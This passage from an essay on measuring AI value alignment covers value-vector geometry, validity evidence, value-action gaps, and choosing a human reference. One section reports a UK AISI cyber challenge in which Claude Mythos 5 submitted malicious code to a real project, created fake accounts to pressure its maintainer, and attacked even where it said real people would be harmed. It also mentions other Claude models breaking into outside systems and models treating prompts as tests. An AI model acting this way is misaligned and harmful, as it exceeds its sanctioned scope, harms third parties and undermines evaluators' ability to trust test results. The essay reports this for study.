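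Park and colleagues analysed the model's last step and left its intermediate layers, where researchers usually steer, for later work. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) examines which angles stay the same under changes to a model that don't alter its predictions. Such changes can alter angles freely inside the attention mechanism, which controls how words in a text influence one another, but they don't affect the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Abootorabi and colleagues took their vectors from the residual stream, so this objection doesn't apply to them. Yao, Li and Liu add that angles may still be specific to one trained model unless they remain stable when developers repeat the training. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to expect some stability.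 It argues that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can favour the ordinary inner product even though the training objective doesn't.

An unsuitable inner product seems more likely to hide Schwartz's circular order of values than to create it, because nothing in training favours that order over others. This makes the near-zero results for optimisation methods more doubtful than the correlation of 0.51. The vectors from those methods may contain a coherent value direction along with large components that hardly affect the output but dominate an ordinary cosine. Researchers could test this by repeating the optimisation from different starting points and averaging the resulting vectors.

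### Knowing about a conflict without taking a side

Even if all these problems were solved and a model's vectors matched the circle perfectly, the angles wouldn't show which values the model favours. In a perfect match, the vector for power (control over resources) would point directly opposite the vector for universalism (concern for all people). Suppose a mayor asks two such models whether to sell the town's reservoir to a company that will pay well and raise the price of water. One recommends the sale because it would strengthen the mayor's position, and the other advises against it because poorer residents would suffer. Both could represent the conflict between power and universalism in exactly the same way, because recognising the conflict is part of understanding the question and doesn't determine the answer.

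CAA shows this directly. Suppose a developer turns the second model into the first by permanently adding a constant vector $s$, which favours power, to one layer's activations. A researcher then extracts the value vectors again from that layer:

$$\left[a(q,y^{+})+s\right]-\left[a(q,y^{-})+s\right]=a(q,y^{+})-a(q,y^{-})$$

The constant cancels, so every value vector and every angle stays the same even though the model's advice has changed. Relational comparison has this limitation in general. Here it arises because the vectors are made by subtraction, which removes information about where the model's activations lie along the value directions. The model's priorities depend partly on that information.

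The correlation of 0.51 also measures fit to a theory of how values relate to one another, not to any person's priorities. The Schwartz circle is meant to describe both generous and domineering people, so fitting it doesn't bring a model closer to either group's priorities.

### What would turn angles into a measure of agreement

Researchers could first replace the theoretical matrix with correlations between values in people's survey answers, as Rozen and colleagues did for questionnaires. This would remove the assumption of equal spacing and let them use how closely one human population matches another as a benchmark. The comparison would still measure agreement about how values relate to each other.

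To measure whether a model and people agree about priorities, researchers need a position on each value for both. They could collect answers to open dilemmas from people with known value profiles and run those answers through the model. If answers from people who prize security produced activations further along the security direction than other people's answers did, after accounting for topic and style, researchers could use the direction as a scale and place the model's own unprompted answers on it. They would also need to show that moving the activations along that direction changes which of two competing values the model favours.

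Another approach is to measure how strongly the model's output expresses each value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) have a language model rank a response among texts whose intensity they have already estimated, on a scale from −10 (opposes the value) to 10 (supports it). When several models rated texts directly, the average variance between them was 12.6, and they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value 48% of the time. Ranking reduced these figures to 2.1 and 29%, but with that much disagreement, small differences between a model and a person are still unconvincing.

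Once both have a profile, the angles could help to compare them. If $g$ lists the gaps between the two profiles and $T$ is the matrix of similarities between values, with ones on its diagonal, a researcher could use

$$d^2=g^{\top}Tg$$

Moving one point from caring for close others to concern for all people, its neighbour on the circle, gives a distance of 0.31, while moving it to dominance, on the opposite side, gives 2. Ordinary Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases. However, the formula wrongly gives a distance of zero when two opposite values rise by the same amount, so it would have to supplement the list of separate gaps.

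## Does a close score predict how a model behaves?

A score showing that an assistant's values are close to its users' values describes only answers, texts or activations already collected. When a developer reports such a score, most readers will take it as a forecast of how the assistant will act. Whether it supports that forecast is a question of validity, which psychologists judge using several kinds of evidence.

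### What validity would require

A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with other measures of the same thing, or of things that theory links to it. If a model's values appear close to people's in its questionnaire answers, they should also appear close in its free text and its choices between options.

Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't merely track something else. An alignment score shouldn't mostly reflect a model's size, its politeness or its tendency to choose answers near the middle of the scale.

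A measure has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test. Some researchers call this ecological validity when the scores predict behaviour in realistic tasks.

A model's stated values might predict its own choices, so that a model that endorses benevolence also acts on it. But someone choosing between two assistants also needs the one with the better score to behave better, and that may not happen even if each model is fairly consistent with its own stated values.

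### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* tests whether the values models state match the actions they choose. Its 132 scenarios pair 12 countries with 11 topics. For each scenario and each of 56 values, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models rated how much they agreed with each value in each scenario, and separately chose between the two actions.

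The average F1 between statements and choices ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. As in *ValueCompass*, F1 here reflects only agreement about rejected values. Rejections make up 20% to 30% of the answers, so random answers would score about 0.3. A model's statement and choice conflicted in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs.

For GPT-4o-mini, 15% of the pairs conflicted. Roughly 29% would have conflicted if its choices had been unrelated to its statements, so its statements do help predict its choices. The L1 distance between the two sets of answers was also small for most of GPT-4o-mini's values, but it was large for a few, such as independence and choosing one's own goals.

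GPT-3.5-turbo scored low mainly because it rejected values and then picked the actions that express them, which happened in 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts. Together with its F1 score, this implies that it picked the action expressing a value about 97% of the time, whether it had endorsed or rejected the value. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did the opposite, endorsing a value and then choosing the action against it in 903 of its 1,106 conflicts.

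Some conflicts may come from the actions themselves. One model rejected "social power" at work in India, then chose an action in which someone makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. The study counts this as a contradiction, but many managers who dislike power also do these things. One of the researchers sorted about 7,100 conflicts by the harm they might cause and placed only about 480 in a harm category, mostly discrimination.

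### Does reasoning close the gap?

Choosing between two ready-made actions is still a kind of questionnaire. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had models write advice instead, using 4,941 scenarios in which a user wants guidance on a dilemma. For each scenario, the model stated whether its advice should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. It then wrote one reply immediately and another after four steps of written reasoning. Two other language models identified the values in the replies and agreed reasonably well with human annotators (a kappa of about 0.62).

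The table gives F1 averaged over the three labels, for the 500 scenarios that all four models answered.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than chance, but reasoning improved the match between stated and expressed values only for Gemini. Rakshit and colleagues call this failure "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that invokes values without making the reply follow them. The effect is small. GPT-4o's distance between stated and expressed values rose from 0.1685 to 0.1785 over the full set of scenarios. With ten values per reply, that is one extra one-step mismatch in every five replies.

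The scoring treats a value as neutral if a reply doesn't mention it, so leaving a value out can count as a mismatch. GPT-4o often brought up power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but took no stance on them in its replies. A reply that leaves out achievement to focus on someone's safety hasn't violated achievement, and it may be better advice. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from omitting values, which is much less worrying than acting against values the model endorsed.

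Rakshit and colleagues got larger improvements by having a second system rewrite finished replies than by having it correct the reasoning. But the rewriting system relies on the same software that scores the replies, so it may partly have learned to get high scores.

### Test scores and realistic tasks

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compares models with one another, which is closer to how people use alignment scores. It gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations. The scores showed some convergent validity. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47), as in people. Respect for authority correlated with benevolent sexism, which idealises women as needing protection (0.43), and concern for fairness correlated negatively with hostile sexism (−0.37). With 17 models, a correlation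 has to reach about 0.48 to pass the usual significance test, so none of the three is statistically significant on its own, but all have the sign that theory predicts.

The models then did three ordinary tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. In all three, the questionnaire scores had weak or negative correlations with behaviour, whereas people's scores on such tests correlate positively with their behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth, which can count against a candidate for a senior job.

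One likely explanation is that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't. A distance calculated from the questionnaire answers would have the same weakness, because it adds no information to them.

The negative correlations are less certain than the lack of a strong positive one. This part of the study used only 16 models and one task for each trait. Within a family, larger models tended to show more racial bias in housing while scoring lower on the racism questionnaire. Larger models may also have more information about the neighbourhoods, and a model needs information about which areas are richer to consistently steer white users towards them. In that case, the task partly measures knowledge, and the behavioural measure, not the questionnaire, lacks discriminant validity.

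Ye and colleagues' value scores did better, identifying the safer of two models fairly well. This might be because the scores came from written advice instead of ratings. But the sample was again small, and the scores were predicting the result of another test.

### A model that called the attack harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a much starker gap. In July 2026, it ran a security challenge in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while also having access to the real internet. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026),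 Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

Researchers at the institute then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. On a survey question about whether it is acceptable to sabotage a stranger's software, this model would probably have scored very close to the public.

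The model's behaviour doesn't fit well with the explanation that it had the right values and the wrong facts. It often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but Järviniemi and colleagues judged its justifications for this conclusion invalid, and when asked, it stated that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies.

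The attack rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the original tests ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its general-release models. Recent models also often treat prompts as possible tests, so the values they report may show only how they answer in those cases.

### What an average leaves out

A mean distance can hide a failure like this even if the test includes it. Suppose a researcher compares two models with people in 1,000 scenarios, on a scale from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement). Model A is 0.1 away from people in every scenario. Model B is 0.0991 away in 999 of them. In the last, a user asks for help poisoning a reservoir. Everyone in the human reference would refuse, but model B helps, so its distance there is 1. Both models have a mean distance of about 0.1.

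| Summary of the 1,000 gaps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Median | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Root mean square | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| Mean, with the reservoir counted 1,000 times | 0.100 | 0.550 |
| Largest gap | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The mean can't distinguish the models, and the median gives a slightly better score to the one that helps the poisoner. Squaring the gaps, as Euclidean distance does, barely helps. Weighting scenarios by severity works, but somebody has to choose the weights. Using the largest gap also works, although a single misread answer could produce that gap.

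All of these remedies work only if the test includes the situations in which the model fails. If a model fails in one situation in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 situations has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Even if a model passes 1,000 independent scenarios, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

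Taking the mean also lets good behaviour elsewhere offset any error. Model B was 0.0009 closer to people than model A in each of the other 999 scenarios, which was exactly enough to offset the poisoning. Most people regard some prohibitions as absolute, so no amount of extra politeness or fairness makes up for breaking them. A developer who agrees should count violations separately instead of including them in an average.

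How often a model fails depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. A search for similar cases in about 481 million transcripts from tests and training found the same four and no others as severe. That is fewer than one in 100 million, whereas Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five of AISI's challenge. The models and conditions differed, and most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model little chance to do such damage, since only 9.2 million passed a first scan for signs of internet access. An average over all of them is therefore a very poor guide to how a model behaves in the few situations where it could cause serious harm.

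Averages also hide ordinary differences between contexts. In the value-action study, GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.67 for scenarios set in the United States and 0.47 for those set in the Philippines. The value of choosing one's own goals had the largest value-action gap of all 56 values in the Philippines, but only a small one in the United States.

### When changing one value shifts others

A score describes a model as it was on the day of the test. If the developer then trains or prompts the model to close a gap on one value, other values can move as well, as they did in the transfer tests with steering vectors. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured this with 29,568 pairs of scenarios and actions. Four models judged the actions before and after prompts that strengthened security or suppressed power, stimulation or hedonism. To compare strong and weak interventions, Chen and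 Shen divide the average shift in each other value $w$ by the size of the gain on the target value $v$:

$$\tilde\delta_v(w)=\frac{\text{average shift in }w}{|\text{gain on }v|}$$

If a prompt raises security by 0.10 and conformity by 0.05, the figure for conformity is 0.5. But this average can be zero even when conformity moves a lot, because it may rise in half of the scenarios and fall in the other half. Chen and Shen therefore also correlate the shifts in each pair of values across scenarios. They put the correlations in a matrix $R$ and summarise it as

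$$\text{tax}=\frac{\lVert R\rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and 10 is the number of values.

Similar gains came with different amounts of joint movement. When the prompts suppressed power, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a gain of 0.11 with a tax of 0.09, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.12 with a tax of 0.14. Conformity, tradition and security moved most consistently with other values. The prompts meant to suppress stimulation had the opposite effect on GPT-4o-mini at all three prompt lengths that Chen and Shen tried.

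The values moved together only weakly, though. Every reported tax from prompting lies between 0.09 and 0.15. Chen and Shen presumably left out each value's correlation with itself, because those perfect correlations alone would give a tax of 1. If so, a tax of 0.15 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.05 between the shifts in two values. The term "tax" also implies that all joint movement is undesirable. But security and conformity are neighbours on the Schwartz circle, so a person who came to care more about one might well care more about the other, and the same change in a model would be consistent with the theory.

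### A scale with published validity evidence

Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of a measure of a related construct, how far users feel that a system shares their values. To build the questionnaire in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, they collected 1,429 items from existing questionnaires, removed duplicates and irrelevant ones, and had seven experts rate the remaining 274. They kept 106 items based on those ratings. Then 607 people rated an AI system in a video or written scenario, and 518 responses remained after checks for carelessness.

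Kaiser's rule gave eight factors and parallel analysis gave six, but the scree plot bent after two, so the researchers kept two. These are "value understanding", which is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user, and "value manifestation", which is whether its actions reflect it. In a separate sample of 259 people, the two-factor structure fitted a 13-item version well, with a comparative fit index of 0.969 and reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.91.

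Hegemann and colleagues then tested predictions that could have failed:

- **Convergent validity.** People who felt that a system shared their values should also trust it and find it less creepy. The two factors correlated at 0.60 and 0.64 with trust, and at −0.45 and −0.54 with creepiness.
- **Discriminant validity.** The scale shouldn't just measure enthusiasm for technology, and its correlations with that were only 0.11 and 0.17. Its overlap with each part of the trust questionnaire also stayed below the usual limit of 0.85, though the highest figure, for reliability and competence, was 0.76.
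- **Known groups.** A self-driving car that turned carefully across traffic should score higher than one that took a risk, and it did. The difference in value manifestation was 0.81 standard deviations.

In another known-groups test, a travel assistant planned a budget trip to London, and a worse version planned an expensive one to London, Ontario. The worse version scored 0.96 standard deviations lower on value manifestation, but getting the city wrong is mainly incompetence. Response bias could also account for part of the split into two factors, because all eight items on understanding are positively worded and all five on manifestation are negatively worded.

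Few alignment scores have comparable supporting evidence, but a known-groups test would be easy to arrange. A researcher could train one copy of a model to favour dominance and another to favour caring for others, then check whether the score places the second copy closer to people who value benevolence. Copies trained to differ only in politeness should get nearly the same score.

However, the scale measures users' impressions, not the system's values. Participants watched or read about a system instead of using one, and the study didn't test whether their ratings predict its later behaviour. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn to seem understanding without understanding anyone, and advise developers to pair the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on users' impressions.

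## Is the model closest to people the best aligned one?

Suppose that an alignment score were reliable, had the same meaning for people and models, and predicted behaviour. The model with the best score would still be the best aligned only if three further claims were true:

1. The human reference is the right target.
2. An AI system should have the same values as the people in that reference, given the job it does.
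3. A system that shares people's values has aims compatible with theirs.

Researchers often take these claims for granted. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) nearly assumes the conclusion in its working definition of alignment, "humans and AI agents acting in ways that agree with each other". Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 alignment papers, most of which don't define values, and recorded whether each one holds that AI should follow human values. Pairs of readers gave the same answer for only 57% of papers on average, hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.09). The question may have been too vague, but a paper that openly argued for the position should have been easy to classify.

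### Which people, and which summary of them?

According to Smart and colleagues, 91% of the papers don't say which group's values a model should follow. One exception is the paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which says that the people it used as a reference were "mostly our labelers and researchers".

Researchers who name a group still have to decide how to summarise it. Suppose half of a population rates tradition 1 out of 7 and the other half rates it 7. The table compares four models with this population.

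| Model's rating of tradition | Distance between averages | Wasserstein distance from the population | Average distance from a user | Largest distance from a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 or 7, by coin toss | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Same as the current user's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If half of the people answer 1 and half answer 7, a model that always answers 4 matches the average perfectly but is three points away from every person. Comparing it with individuals doesn't show whether 4 is a good answer, because any fixed rating from 1 to 7 is also three points away on average: moving closer to one camp moves it equally far from the other. Squaring the distances favours 4, but only because it penalises large gaps more heavily, which isn't an argument for compromise. A 4 may be a fair basis for the rules of a school that both camps share, but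 it suits nobody when the assistant is helping someone plan their own wedding.

Matching the distribution has a different weakness. The coin-tossing model gets the same perfect score as the model that adapts to its user, even though the coin-tossing model gives half its users the opposite of their own view.

Training on human feedback usually pools the judgements of many raters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof that this is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose raters choose between 1, 4 and 7, and each gives two points to the option closest to their own view, one to the next and none to the last. If half the raters prefer 1 and half prefer 7, all three options tie with an average of one point. If the share who prefer 1 grows to 51%, option 1 wins with 1.02 points, against 1.00 for the compromise,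 option 4, and 0.98 for option 7, so in this simple case a tiny majority decides the result for everyone.

The adaptive model does best on every measure in the table, which is why matching individual users is appealing. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe this as a finer-grained alternative to calibrating a model to a population, which risks stereotyping people by treating a group as uniform. But an assistant that matches each user's values will match cruel values when the user holds them.

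### What people value and what they ought to value

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or moral values. These often diverge. A gambler's behaviour reveals a preference for gambling, but that preference might disappear if the gambler understood the odds, and stopping might be in their interest either way. Gabriel also points out that some preferences are malicious, and that people who have had few opportunities may want less because they have adapted to having less. A model that matched these people's stated priorities would help to perpetuate their lack of opportunity.

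One remedy is to aim for people's considered values, meaning what they would value if they were informed and reasoned well. Nobody can survey people in that ideal state, so a researcher would have to correct real answers by some standard, and the score would depend on that standard. Better information also might not remove cruelty, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) offers a more practical starting point by defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Researchers can then ask people about real choices and the criteria behind them, which should produce better evidence of considered values than a rating from 1 to 7.

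Even perfect evidence of what people value wouldn't settle what they ought to value because, as Gabriel argues, people can be mistaken in what they do and what they believe. In a society that accepted slavery, the model closest to the average citizen would also have represented slavery as acceptable.

Survey evidence is still relevant. As Gabriel notes, developers can align a system only with somebody's beliefs about value, because nobody has direct access to value itself. Shared moral beliefs also help communities to cooperate, whether or not those beliefs are objectively true. He therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles among people who disagree, and considers three:

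- **Existing agreement.** People with different moral outlooks may already support the same principles, such as human rights. But the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid certain harms, so they give little guidance about which goals to pursue.
- **A veil of ignorance.** People choose principles without knowing who they are or what they believe. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and would probably want opportunities for human control.
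- **Social choice.** A voting rule or similar procedure combines individual views. Mathematical results show that every such rule violates some condition that seems reasonable.

These procedures needn't produce a value profile. Someone who didn't know which camp they belonged to might well choose a rule that no single rating of tradition can express, such as "follow the user's view of tradition in the user's own affairs, and protect other people from harm".

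### Should an assistant share its user's ambitions?

Suppose an ambitious user rates benevolence 6, self-direction 5, achievement 5 and power 4. The same user might want an assistant that is just as kind and independent-minded but not competitive or controlling, with ratings of 6, 5, 2 and 1. An assistant that copied the user's profile would have a distance of 0 from the user, while one with the desired profile would have a distance of 4.24. Choosing the assistant closest to the user would therefore select the copy over the one the user wants.

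There is some evidence that people want AI to have different priorities from their own. In Lau and colleagues' study of 75 models, people rated agency much lower than any other quality they might want in an AI system.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. The paper suggests that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. Such an assistant respects the user's values, allows them to change, and doesn't manipulate them. It also considers other people's interests, so it may refuse a request that would harm them.

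If a user is torn between a job abroad and caring for a parent, a good assistant explains the options and leaves the choice to the user. Two assistants could do this equally well even if they rated achievement very differently as a value, because doing it well depends on how they treat the user's priorities.

According to the paper, training on human feedback already works partly in this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it reflects their own priorities in life. Successful training on these judgements may therefore give a model a different value profile from its raters'.

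Priorities also differ between roles. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians focus on diagnosis and treatment. Both accept the same broad principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' autonomy, but averaging their priorities could produce an assistant suited to neither job.

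The difficulty is deciding who defines the role. A company could decide that a "good assistant" is one that keeps users talking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that everyone affected should negotiate the standards, and that developers could use standards people would hypothetically accept where real negotiation is impractical. But a developer can easily be wrong about what others would accept. Li also points out that in real negotiation, communities with fewer resources for organising may have less influence over the result.

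Researchers can still use a distance with a suitable human reference. They can ask people which values an assistant should uphold, as *ValueCompass* did, instead of which values guide their own lives. The target profile then describes the assistant's role rather than the user, but it still leaves out rules about how to treat the user's own values.

### The same values, held by rivals

If a person and a model give matching ratings to every value, including 6 out of 6 for power, the distance between their profiles is 0. But if each wants power for itself, they are rivals. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant mocks this kind of harmony with a story about two kings who both wanted Milan. Francis I of France is supposed to have pledged, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also".

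Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if stating it in general terms requires referring back to the person who has it, and agent-neutral if it doesn't. *Reasons for Action*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classifies egoism as agent-relative and utilitarianism as agent-neutral. An egoist has reason to promote their own good, while a utilitarian has reason to promote everyone's.

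The same distinction applies to values. Let $c$ be the share of control that the person has over some resource, with the rest going to the model, and let $w$ be the weight that each places on power. Then

$$U_{\text{person}}=wc,\qquad U_{\text{rival}}=w(1-c),\qquad U_{\text{helper}}=wc$$

The rival wants control for itself, while the helper wants the person to have it. A value profile records how much power matters but not whose, so the person, the rival and the helper all have the same entry for power, $w$, even though the rival loses whatever the person gains.

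Power is the clearest case, but most of the other values are also relative to the person who holds them. Hedonism is about one's own pleasure and achievement about one's own success. Tradition usually means one's own inherited customs, so devout members of two hostile religions could have identical value profiles. Even benevolence, in Schwartz's theory, concerns the people close to oneself, so two loving parents can compete for the same school place. It also isn't obvious who would count as close to a language model. Universalism is the main exception, since it concerns the welfare of everyone.

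Values that refer to their holder don't always cause conflict. Two neighbours who each want a safe home can both have one, and may help each other get it. Conflict arises when only one side can have what both want, as with Milan or final control over a computer system.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues illustrate the point in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) with a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that the person wants coffee. They write that "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The robot should want the person to have coffee. To solve this, they model the situation as a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, determined by what the human wants. The human knows what that is, and the robot has to learn it from what the human does.

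At the start of this game, the robot may know almost nothing about the person's priorities. A profile based on its beliefs could be far from the person's, even though the robot aims to serve the person. The rival's profile matches the person's exactly, but its aim conflicts with theirs. The game assumes that the human has a fixed reward function and knows it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes this, but the distinction between wanting coffee and wanting someone else to have it doesn't depend on that assumption.

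A better test would use outcomes that specify who benefits. Researchers could ask a model to choose between outcomes such as "the user controls the budget" and "the AI system controls the budget", then fit utilities to its choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did for other outcomes. The helper and the rival would then get opposite results. This would still only measure what the model chooses in a test.

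### Uses for a descriptive score

Researchers can accept all these objections and still use similarity scores, as long as they treat the scores as descriptions. A score can show that a model's answers resemble those of some groups more than others, as Santurkar and colleagues found for American opinion polls. Users may want to know which groups a model resembles, even if no group's opinions are the right target.

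A developer can also use scores to compare versions of a model. If a new version rates security much higher than the last one on the same questions, the developer should find out why. This comparison doesn't need an ideal human profile, and any response bias that both versions share matters less. The difference might still come from how the new version uses the rating scale.

Similarity to a user is most clearly relevant when a developer says an assistant adapts to people's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested several ways of adapting a model to a person's values. They used the value profiles of 152 people, selected from 959 Americans to be as different as possible, and asked Llama 3.1 8B for advice on dilemmas in which values conflict.

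Their main method selects the values that matter for each question. A language model gives each value $v$ a relevance $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the program multiplies this by the user's mean-centred rating $u_v$:

$$s_v=u_v\,r_v$$

Suppose a user asks about moving abroad for a promotion. Achievement has a rating of 1.2 and a relevance of 1, caring for close others has a rating of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.5, and personal security has a rating of −0.5 and a relevance of 1. Multiplying each rating by its relevance gives 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. The prompt therefore includes an instruction to emphasise achievement and caring, and to give security less priority.

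Another language model rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh computed the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own. The last column shows an automatic rating of how well each reply's reasoning supported its advice.

| Information or training | Rank correlation with the user | Reasoning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
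| Full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values plus extra training | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details made almost no difference, which supports matching individuals rather than groups. The replies closest to users' values also had the lowest ratings for reasoning in this table. Human ratings fell less, from 4.10 without personalisation to 3.88 with the closest method. The automatic judge may have rated replies lower because of the values they expressed.

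The gains may also be less noticeable to users than the correlations imply. Selecting values in the prompt raised people's ratings of how present those values were in the replies by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale. People didn't rate the values in replies from the method with extra training.

Personalisation worked least well for self-enhancement values such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. A developer could use this result to find users whose priorities the assistant neglects. The assistant needn't become ambitious to serve them better, just as a career adviser can take a client's ambition seriously without sharing it.

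Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice fitted to someone's values is likely to persuade them more. A company could use the same value profile to sell its users things they don't need, and its assistant could get an equally high alignment score.
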